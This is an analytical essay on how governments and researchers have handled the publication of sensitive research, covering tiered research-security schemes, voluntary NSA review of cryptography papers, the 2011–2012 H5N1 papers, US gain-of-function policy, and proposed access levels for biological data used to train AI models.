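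Research in green fields would be fully open, while research in red fields would be classified or limited to Americans. Yellow fields would be a new middle category for unclassified work that needs some care. In some yellow fields, researchers could work only with allied countries and would have to register the project. In others, a university's research security officer would assess each collaboration.

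Wagner and Simon sort fields along three dimensions, which they take from the National Academies:

- The nature of the risk is the kind of harm, such as a transfer of military capability or the loss of a technological lead.
- Likelihood is how probable the harm is, given for example whether foreign intelligence services are actively targeting the field.
- Consequences are how severe the harm would be, and whether anyone could reverse it.

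A field is green if all three are low and yellow if at least one is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences would be catastrophic, however unlikely.

Suppose the university team with the new training method wants to develop it further with a laboratory in London, and two reviewers score the work. They agree that the likelihood of harm is high, because foreign intelligence services target AI research, and that the consequences are elevated. But one reviewer rates the nature of the risk as high, which makes the work red and rules out the London laboratory. The other rates it as elevated, which makes the work yellow and allows the project to go ahead once the team registers it.

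The scheme depends entirely on the difference between "elevated" and "high" but does not define it. The nature of a risk is also odd to score, because it is a type of harm rather than an amount. Reviewers could easily agree on all the facts and still disagree about the grade.

### Whether AI can be yellow

Wagner and Simon provisionally place AI and machine learning in red, as one of seven "boundary" fields that need further discussion. They say this is because two or more dimensions are "elevated", but under their own rule that makes a field yellow, and red requires two that are high. They describe red as the secure default for the boundary fields, so AI seems to be red by default rather than because of its score.

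The scoring may not matter much, because they also say that existing government lists of critical technologies largely define the red fields in advance. AI is on both of the main current lists. The White House science office's list of February 2024 has 18 entries, including artificial intelligence. The Pentagon's list of November 2025 has six, including "applied artificial intelligence".

The Pentagon's list matches Wagner and Simon's choices better than the White House list does. They put all six of the Pentagon's areas in red, at least provisionally. But they put civilian work on advanced materials, robotics, communication networks and space technology in yellow, even though the White House list includes all four. If that pattern holds, AI as a whole can't be yellow while the Pentagon lists it.

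Wagner and Simon suggest that theoretical machine learning and natural language processing might be yellow or green, and that computer vision might be yellow. Autonomous targeting and other military AI would stay red. These ratings work well enough for research with a single use. But large language models came out of natural language processing, so a literal reading would put much of the research behind today's most capable general-purpose models at the safer end of the scale. An expert panel could also rate the same general training method green based on its subject or red based on its most dangerous use.

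The authors call the scheme a working hypothesis, and they compiled the table of fields with help from an AI model, so they expect others to correct the details. The scheme's reliance on government lists is a more basic weakness. The Pentagon cut its list from 14 areas to six in 2025, and a similar change could move a field from one colour to another even if the research stayed the same. In 2006 government auditors found an older Pentagon list of militarily critical technologies "of limited value", partly because it was largely out of date.

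The yellow category would also do little to restrict publication. It governs who takes part in a project, and the proposed register would record the field, institutions and partners, but not proprietary details of the research. In the example, the team could not invite a laboratory in Beijing to join if its field were limited to allies, but it could still post the finished paper online, where that laboratory could read it. Only the red category would restrict who can read the results, through classification or export controls.

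This approach makes some sense if the worry is know-how, which the Corson panel thought people learned by working together, but less if the worry is an algorithmic insight that a competent reader can learn from the paper. Under the scheme, yellow research can be published about as freely as green.

Limits on collaborators are also hard to reconcile with the 1985 directive that Wagner and Simon base their scheme on, because the directive protects the conduct of research as well as its publication. A voluntary scheme avoids this problem as long as universities run it themselves. But Wagner and Simon suggest the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, as one of the bodies that could register projects. Researchers might not believe a promise that nobody would use the register for enforcement.

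### The European formula

European policy relies on the principle that research should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", instead of on a list. Biggs (2026), in *Moving Past a Binary Framework*, traces the phrase to the European Union's rules for research data in its Horizon 2020 funding programme. Researchers had to state which datasets they would open, which they would keep closed, and why. They could close a dataset for reasons such as privacy, security or intellectual property.

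Governments then began to use the phrase for international research as a whole. Canada adopted a version in 2019, with "secure" in place of "closed", and the G7 countries did the same in 2021. In 2024 the Council of the European Union included the original wording in its recommendation on research security. Biggs finds the Council's text unclear about whether the principle covers only research outputs or the cooperation itself.

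Biggs thinks the phrase suits data, because a researcher either shares a given piece of data or doesn't. Applied to collaboration, it suggests that any gain in security must reduce openness. Researchers then see security as a threat to their work, and security officials have an excuse to restrict too much. He would rather describe openness and security as complementary, since partners who trust each other's safeguards can share more.

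That may be right about partnerships, but the trade-off in the European formula is real for publication, which has more in common with data. The team with the training method can publish its equations or withhold them, and trust between partners won't keep a published equation from a rival. The former White House official in FAS's essay likewise calls it "incoherent" to want information in the open yet inaccessible to the Chinese government.

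The European formula is weak because it doesn't say what makes closure necessary or who decides. Two people who disagreed about whether the training method was too dangerous to publish could both cite it. The Corson panel's four conditions define when closure is necessary, in terms that an author and an official could at least argue about.

### Do vague labels spread?

The main objection to every version of the gray area is that officials will keep enlarging it. An official who clears a harmful paper may be blamed for it, while one who restricts a harmless paper rarely suffers. Universities have similar incentives. According to FAS, administrators who are unsure whether a project is allowed often take the most cautious course to avoid liability and reputational damage.

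The history of CUI gives this objection some support. President Obama's order told agencies to review their categories and remove the label where they could, but JASON found that the number of categories had continued to grow. The National Academies have written that the label "has blurred the lines for fundamental research". Some university officials have reported that the Energy Department and other agencies now treat almost all basic research as risky, but this claim is second-hand and the FAS essay gives no figures for it.

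Wagner and Simon reply that researchers already face vague limits, even without a formal middle category. Scientists have to guess which collaborations will get them into trouble, and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. Joint work between American and Chinese scientists has fallen sharply since 2017, even in fields far from any military use. With a clear yellow category, researchers would at least know what they may do.

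Uncertainty probably explains only part of that decline. The pandemic disrupted travel and study, and China has restricted foreign access to some of its own research data. The reply is also an argument for clear categories, and the Quincy scheme is not yet clear about AI. It puts machine learning in red but notes that parts of it may belong in yellow or green, so researchers would still have to guess which category applies to their work.

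The Corson panel offered better protection against the spread of restrictions. A technology had to meet all four conditions before it could be restricted, the agency had sixty days to comment, and the university could publish over its objections. The panel also wanted a tally of restrictions, which, if kept up to date, would have let anyone check whether the reports about the Energy Department are true.

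## Cryptography: voluntary review before publication

When the Corson panel proposed letting universities publish over an agency's objections, American cryptographers were already trying a similar arrangement. Under a 1981 plan, they could send their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review and were free to ignore its advice. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects those of the US government.

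Cryptography is probably the closest precedent to AI in form, because a published cipher (a method for encrypting messages) is nearly a working tool. The Corson panel thought that papers rarely convey practical know-how well, but a good paper on a cipher leaves out very little. One example is RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at MIT in 1977. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product with a second number. Anyone can use these to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, and nobody knew a practical way to recover them from a large enough product. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* sets out the whole procedure in four steps for the sender and four for the recipient. A competent programmer could turn those steps into software. The equations for an AI training method are about as easy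 to pass on, although the reader also needs chips to use them.

### The letter and the secrecy orders

Governments had dominated cryptography for centuries, but by the 1970s banks and other businesses also needed to protect data, and academics had begun publishing on the subject. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium at Cornell University with several important papers. Joseph Meyer then wrote to warn the IEEE that the presentations might break arms export law, which covered technical information about cryptography. He gave only his home address, but a reporter found that he worked for the NSA. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson report, the NSA's director denied trying to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer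 had acted on his own.

The letter still frightened people. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper. Martin Hellman of Stanford later recalled a university lawyer telling him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the work. The symposium went ahead, the government did nothing, and the MIT group resumed its mailings. *Scientific American* had already described RSA to the public that August.

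The government had clearer powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office sends applications that may be sensitive to defence agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Act also provides compensation for losing the use of the invention. A patent official said in the 1980s that in one year the office had referred about 6,000 of 125,000 applications to the Defense Department and issued about 150 secrecy orders.

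One order in 1978 covered an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The Patent Office did not tell him why it had imposed the order, how long it would last or whether he could appeal. Another order covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle planned to sell. Both cases drew protests and press coverage, and the government withdrew the orders within months. In the Seattle case, Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived".

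Secrecy orders apply only to people who seek patents, so they don't reach an academic who simply publishes or a company that keeps its training method as a trade secret. Orders can also come too late. In the summer of 1986, Shamir and two colleagues in Israel gave talks in America, Europe and Israel on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret information. They also applied for an American patent. At the US Army's request, the Patent Office then imposed a secrecy order, and Shamir had to write to colleagues telling them to destroy their copies of the paper, according to the book *Moths to the Flame*. Landau (1988) reports that the researchers soon got the order lifted, apparently with help from the NSA.

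### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The NSA worried that open research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or show them that their existing ciphers were weak and needed replacing. Publications might also expose weaknesses in American systems, some of which dated from shortly after the Second World War. In 1979 the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, made these concerns public and called for a dialogue with academics.

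Funding also caused conflict. In 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it could not fund part of his research for national security reasons, and Inman offered him NSA money instead. Academics feared that the NSA might classify work it funded. The NSF eventually approved the grant, but required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials decided. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest.

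At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA suggested a law that would make it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without its permission. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

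The group recommended a two-year trial. After consulting the technical societies, the NSA would announce which subjects interested it and invite authors to send it manuscripts on those subjects when submitting them to a journal. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee's view would not bind the NSA, and neither the author nor the journal would have to comply with any request.

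Early counts differ slightly. Wallerstein reports that the NSA handled about 46 papers and saw security implications in two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau reports that the agency handled 35 and suggested "minor changes" to two. On either count, the NSA raised concerns about roughly one paper in twenty.

*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce 1984) calls the system a failure and quotes a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too harsh for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, although some submissions may have come from MIT, which already routinely sent the NSA its cryptography papers. The low rate of objections is harder to interpret, because researchers who expected an objection had the most reason not to submit, so the papers the NSA saw may have been unusually harmless.

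The NSA was not fully satisfied either. It feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. Because authors sent manuscripts to journals and the NSA at the same time, outside referees could also read a paper before the agency replied.

Pierce notes that earlier voluntary schemes had mixed results. American press censorship in the First World War largely failed because publications outside the scheme printed the same information. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow code naming the types of military information to withhold. The cryptography plan was not a wartime measure and had no comparably narrow list.

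### Davida's dissent

Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders, was the only member of the study group to reject its plan. He thought reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. For example, the security of RSA depends on how hard it is to factor a number, which means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Factoring is an old problem in pure mathematics, and a faster way to do it would be both a mathematical result and an attack on the cipher.

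He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the government would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. He questioned whether the NSA's efforts were legal, since the Justice Department had already advised that it was unconstitutional to use arms-export rules to stop private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas. He wrote that the NSA should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

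Davida and others thought weak civilian encryption was a bigger danger than foreign governments reading American papers. In 1972 and 1973, the Soviet Union used information from unencrypted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture to buy record amounts of American grain. This is a strong objection to reviewing papers only for the harm publication could do, because withholding a better cipher also leaves people exposed.

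His fear of compulsion was also reasonable. Pierce reports that the NSA responded to poor cooperation by threatening to enforce more restrictive laws, which makes the system look less voluntary than its written terms suggest.

### Differential cryptanalysis

A powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, stayed out of the open literature for years because IBM kept it secret. An IBM team already knew of it when they designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for commercial use, around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA. The government adopted DES as a national standard in 1977 and published the full algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, a member of the design team, revealed those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

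DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds, using a secret key of 56 bits (zeros and ones). In each round it combines some message bits with key bits, flipping a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. It then looks up the results in fixed tables. An attacker who doesn't know the key can't follow a single message through this process, but can learn something by comparing two. If a and b are the two sets of message bits, k is the key and ⊕ is the flipping operation, then:

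(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. The tables make some output differences more likely than others. For one input difference in DES, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, even though sixteen output differences are possible. The attacker predicts a likely chain of differences through all the rounds and has many chosen pairs encrypted. Pairs that produce the predicted difference give clues to the key.

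IBM chose the tables so that no predicted step would succeed more than a quarter of the time and an attacker would need many such steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten succeeding in a row is at most about one in a million. An attack on full DES therefore needs more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted under the victim's key. Coppersmith considers this infeasible.

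After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret because they would have revealed the attack. Outsiders began to find parts of the attack in 1988. In 1990, after about sixteen years of secrecy, Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on another cipher. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) used it to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

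The delay protected the American advantage in attacking ciphers other than DES, which did not need the secrecy because its tables already resisted the attack. Outsiders can't easily judge how useful that advantage was, because any intelligence gained from it would be secret.

The harm is easier to see, because civilian designers spent those years building ciphers without knowing about one of the main threats to them. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) applied the method to versions of several ciphers, including the Japanese cipher FEAL, whose designers had described it as better than DES in several respects. They also found that almost any structural change to DES made it much weaker, so an engineer who altered it to make it faster could ruin its security without realising it. Designers' ignorance of the attack helped American codebreakers,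 but it also left civilian users exposed to anyone else who had privately found it.

Secrecy also damaged trust in DES. Many people suspected that IBM and the NSA had hidden a weakness in it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* summarises an investigation into whether the agency had acted improperly. IBM had designed DES to resist an attack that it was keeping secret, and it could not prove this without revealing the attack.

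An AI developer could similarly use a private discovery to protect its own models from an attack while leaving other developers' models vulnerable. But IBM's secret lasted so long partly because few people outside government were studying cryptography in the 1970s.

### Why review lost its hold

Some of the reasons voluntary review lost influence over cryptography also apply to AI. Much of the research was done abroad, where the NSA's requests had little influence. The programme of the CRYPTO 81 conference, reproduced in *Big Brother in a Quantum World*, lists speakers from universities in West Germany, Sweden and Israel. Biham and Shamir were working in Israel when they published their attack on DES. Copying was also easy, as the MIT group's mailings showed, and it is easier now that researchers post AI papers online.

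Commercial demand also undermined the system. A 1981 report published by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, rejected the assumption that only soldiers and diplomats had major legitimate needs for strong cryptography. Banks needed it for electronic payments, and other companies needed it to protect trade secrets. AI has at least as many commercial uses, so restrictions on research would meet similar resistance.

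Selling encryption encourages disclosure because customers have good reason to distrust a cipher that outsiders can't examine, as the suspicions about DES showed. An AI company, by contrast, can sell access to a model without disclosing its training method, and has a commercial reason to keep that method from competitors. AI companies may therefore resist requests to withhold training methods less than academics resisted the NSA.

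The NSA also had a conflict of interest, because it wanted to read foreign messages while many of the authors wanted to make messages unreadable. It often could not explain an objection without revealing which ciphers it could break. A civilian body reviewing AI papers would not necessarily have either problem, although an intelligence agency that relied on AI might. The NSA's legal threats also lost force after *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a federal court treated source code as protected speech.

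Cryptography was in some respects an unusually easy field to review. Wallerstein estimated that it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another. The NSA also had the expertise to judge their papers. A reviewer of AI research would face far more papers from people with no such ties, and the uses of their methods would be much harder to predict than those of a cipher.

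## Life sciences: publishing findings while restricting methods and data

The NSA's reviewers could ask a cryptographer to delete part of a paper and publish the rest. The main test of partial publication came thirty years later, with two life sciences papers on bird flu. Withholding part of a paper was harder in this case because public health laboratories in many countries might need the deleted part, and someone had to get it to them.

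### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people and often kills them, but does not spread easily between people. In 2011 two teams reported altered versions that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads in people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

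The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that can advise but not give orders. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that couriers brought the manuscripts to eight board members in October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review.

On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete details of the methods and the specific mutations from Fouchier's paper, according to the journal editor's statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The board announced its advice on both papers on 20 December. Under that advice, quoted in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the authors could publish their general conclusions but not "the methodological and other details that could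 enable replication of the experiments".

The board wanted governments to know that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain, without giving anyone instructions for making such a virus. Berns and Casadevall (2012) wrote on the board's behalf in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* that its members had found a risk of public harm "of unusually high magnitude" and thought it outweighed the benefits of full publication.

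Fouchier had described his work at a scientific conference in September and then to journalists. The result was therefore public before the board saw either manuscript, and only the details could still be protected.

### Nobody to deliver the missing pages

Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to cut the papers, on condition that the US government find a way to share the full versions with those who needed them. No such system of managed access existed. Officials would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, in which countries, and how to stop recipients from passing the text on. Security clearances were little help because the papers were unclassified and many of the people who needed them were foreign.

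In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the two studies. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified what they had done, and the participants recommended publishing the papers. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the NSABB to review them again.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's, it voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions once he had made some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's main reasons:

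- The revised papers did not seem to help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal to ferrets and able to spread between them through the air.
- Health officials might use the findings to watch for dangerous strains in animals, assess their risk and choose strains for vaccines.
- Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information, and others might see the United States as holding back something useful to public health.

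The six dissenters thought Fouchier's revised paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They understood it to show that his altered viruses spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted the benefits, because natural strains might evolve differently from the laboratory ones and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

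Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board reversed its position because it had come to understand the public health implications better. The government accepted the new advice on 20 April, as Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

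It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from a lower estimate of the danger and how much from the lack of a way to share the full papers selectively. The members had new facts, but their only practical options were to publish the details for everyone or to withhold them even from health laboratories. Both the majority and the dissenters called for a mechanism to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Some of the twelve might have preferred such a mechanism if it had existed.

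The board still supported partial publication to some extent, advising that Fouchier's paper leave out any further information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly lethal and airborne.

The case also shows how much publication decisions depend on technical judgements, about which experts may disagree. Eighteen people read the same manuscript, heard from its authors and attended the same briefings, but six of them disagreed with the other twelve about what a reader could do with it.

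### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had more power than the American board because European rules require a licence to export certain technology with both civilian and military uses, including technical information about dangerous pathogens. The government held that Fouchier needed a licence before sending his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. He argued that his work was basic research, which the rules exempt, but applied under protest and received the licence in late April 2012.

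Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch district court ruled for the government in 2013, and in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

American officials had spent months negotiating over which passages *Science* would print. The Dutch licence requirement applied earlier, when the author sent his manuscript abroad, so a refusal could have kept the paper from the journal whatever the NSABB advised. A licence also leaves the problem of sharing unsolved, because it only permits or forbids a transfer. Someone still has to find the health laboratories that need the details and get the material to them.

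### Defining research by agent and effect

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government released a policy on "dual-use research of concern". The term covers life-science research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A project came under the policy if it passed two tests. It had to involve one of fifteen listed agents and toxins, such as the plague bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu, and it had to have, or be likely to have, one of seven listed effects:

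- making the harm from the agent worse;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- helping the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Officials and the researcher's institution then judged whether the project met the general definition.

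The list of agents is easy to apply because a microbiologist always knows whether she is working with plague, but it misses any dangerous organism that officials left off. The list of effects can cover an unfamiliar organism, but applying it requires her to predict the result of an experiment she has not yet done. The policy stayed narrow because it covered only research that met the criteria of both lists.

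The policy aimed to find problems at the proposal stage, because the board had seen that reviewers can do little once a manuscript is ready. If other measures could not reduce the risk enough, an agency could ask the authors to redact their papers, classify the work, or end its funding. Only redaction created a category between open and classified for the finished paper, and it depended on the authors' consent.

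The Department of Health and Human Services later added a separate review for experiments that might create or enhance a pandemic pathogen. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the department's panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged. Funding agencies decided which projects the panel would see, so the small number may reflect their referral decisions more than the rarity of such work.

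### The policy in force in December 2026

A 2024 policy combined the two reviews and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office approved a replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the administration released it on 28 July.

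That replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), governs federally funded work as of December 2026. It supersedes the 2024 policy and the older ones on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. Agencies had 120 days, ending in November, to issue detailed guidance.

The new policy still lists effects, but it is no longer limited to listed agents and may apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The government will not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving a listed effect and could seriously harm society. An independent body must first review any project that might meet that definition. Institutions must check all their proposed and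 ongoing life-science research against these criteria, and can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation.

Dropping the list of agents closes a gap, but the policy now depends on forecasting effects. *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, cites two American critics. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general.

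Some evidence supports her concern. The 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials seem to have interpreted a broad definition generously, as with the labels for unclassified information.

The policy mainly withholds funding for experiments, so it prevents some dangerous findings from being made rather than restricting who may read them. It does little about research that companies fund themselves. The government wants a law to cover private work, which only Congress can pass. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects.

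A similar rule for AI capability research would have to define the work it covers by its effects alone from the start, as the biology policy now does. Officials could not begin with a short list that any researcher would recognise, because no general training method is comparable to the plague bacterium.

### Tiered access for a 2025 paper

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper whose authors had already arranged a way to share its sensitive parts. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for potentially dangerous sequences. In *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft summarises how he, Bruce Wittmann and ten colleagues tested that software and found that it could not reliably recognise some dangerous proteins after AI design tools had altered them. They then helped to develop and distribute fixes.

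The team followed a custom from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually keep it quiet until a fix is ready. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) says they delayed disclosure until the fixes were widely in use. The bird flu researchers had no such option, because no one could quickly protect the public against a new flu strain.

Fixing the first flaw took a week or two, but Wittmann said in a Microsoft podcast that the authors spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to include in the paper and how to release the rest. Officials and biosecurity experts gave them contradictory advice, and the journal's reviewers asked for sensitive details that the authors had left out.

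The solution was to deposit the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Those who succeed sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described three tiers, in order of increasing concern:

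1. The first holds the altered protein sequences.
2. The second adds a record of whether the screening software flagged each one.
3. The third holds the code.

To set the tiers, the authors asked how much each item would help someone who wanted to do harm, given that the design tools were already public. This let them publish more. According to Alexanian, they restored a good deal of information they had left out of a preliminary version released in December 2024.

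IBBIS intends most legitimate researchers to get access. Applicants affiliated with a recognisable institution, or with a good explanation for not having an affiliation, should not find it hard to qualify. If the committee refuses an application, it lists its reasons and the applicant can dispute them.

The restrictions have no fixed end date. Microsoft Research says the arrangement provides for "declassification when risks subside", although no government has classified anything. It does not say how anyone would decide that the risks had subsided. The plan for keeping the files safe is more developed. The authors gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

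This arrangement provides what the journals asked the US government to build in 2011, but the authors set it up by contract, without a new law. The published paper also notes that the restricted material exists and explains where to apply for it. Microsoft Research believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to manage dangerous information.

But controlling access was easier than in 2012, because the people who most needed the data were specialists in screening DNA orders, few enough for one committee to vet. The bird flu findings at issue in 2012 mattered to health officials worldwide, including in countries where the virus was circulating, and some of those governments might have resented having to apply to a foreign committee. The scheme also relies on authors wanting to restrict their own work.

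A team with a new AI training method could do the same by publishing the idea and depositing the code and settings under restricted access. But if the main worry is a rival state's best laboratory, the sensitive part is probably the idea itself, which would be in the published paper.

### Biosecurity data levels

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed restricting material at an earlier stage, before AI developers can train on it, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data by the ability it would give an AI model. More than 100 researchers at a conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering had already endorsed data controls in principle.

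The scheme has five biosecurity data levels (BDLs). Their names echo the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two systems do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with usage logs and download limits |
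| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | How easily viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, how severe they are, and how they resist immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What would make viruses from families with human pandemic potential worse than known natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure environment with further checks |

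For the top two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues would use "trusted research environments". A scientist sends her code to the data, runs her analysis there and takes away only results that have passed a check. If she trains a model on the most hazardous data, she can't remove its raw weights. Health researchers already analyze patient records this way, for example through England's OpenSAFELY service, but they don't yet do large AI training runs this way.

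A trusted research environment restricts data more tightly than the IBBIS arrangement, where approved users receive the files and promise not to share them. In the environment, a qualified scientist can use the data without holding a copy. In 2012, nobody had offered the journals an option between publishing the full text and publishing the cut version.

### How strong the evidence is

The proposal rests on the idea that a model trained without the relevant data will lack the corresponding ability. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two examples. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and it performed poorly at predicting the effects of changes in viruses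 that infect humans.

Some of the same authors later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses. The model became better at predicting viral sequences left out of that training, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports results that all point in the same direction but gives no figures, so a reader can't tell from it whether excluding the data removes a dangerous ability or only weakens it.

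The tests also concern sequence data, most of which would fall into BDL-1 unless it came with information about what the sequences do. The stricter levels rest on the further assumption that models need this information, such as measurements of how well a variant spreads, to acquire the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. The immune-escape result also challenges the assumption, because immune evasion belongs in BDL-3 or above and the extra training apparently used only sequences. If models can learn that much from lower-level data, the strictest controls would apply to the wrong data.

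### Deciding before the experiment

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the levels only to new data, because databases around the world already hold copies of the old data that nobody can recall. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind companies as well as government grantees. The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would check the decision within a guaranteed time. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The restrictions would lift for data on a pathogen causing a major ongoing outbreak.

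The proposal addresses several failures of the bird flu episode. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments and written their papers before anyone told them what they could publish, and the rules changed while they waited. Under the proposal, they would have known the likely restrictions when they planned the work, and a body independent of the agency that funded their research would have made the decision.

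Vague wording may prove harder to fix. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises dual-use policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but uses the same phrase to define BDL-1 to BDL-4. The authors expect the new board to replace that phrase with named virus families, types of data and quantities. That would bring back something like a more detailed version of the list of agents that the White House dropped in July 2026.

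The quantities matter because an AI model may need thousands of measurements to learn what makes a virus spread, while an expert might need only a few lines of a paper. The data in the two bird flu papers would probably belong in BDL-4 by type, but there was so little of it that a rule designed for training data might not cover it. The scheme would therefore do little to settle how much detail a paper should include for human readers.

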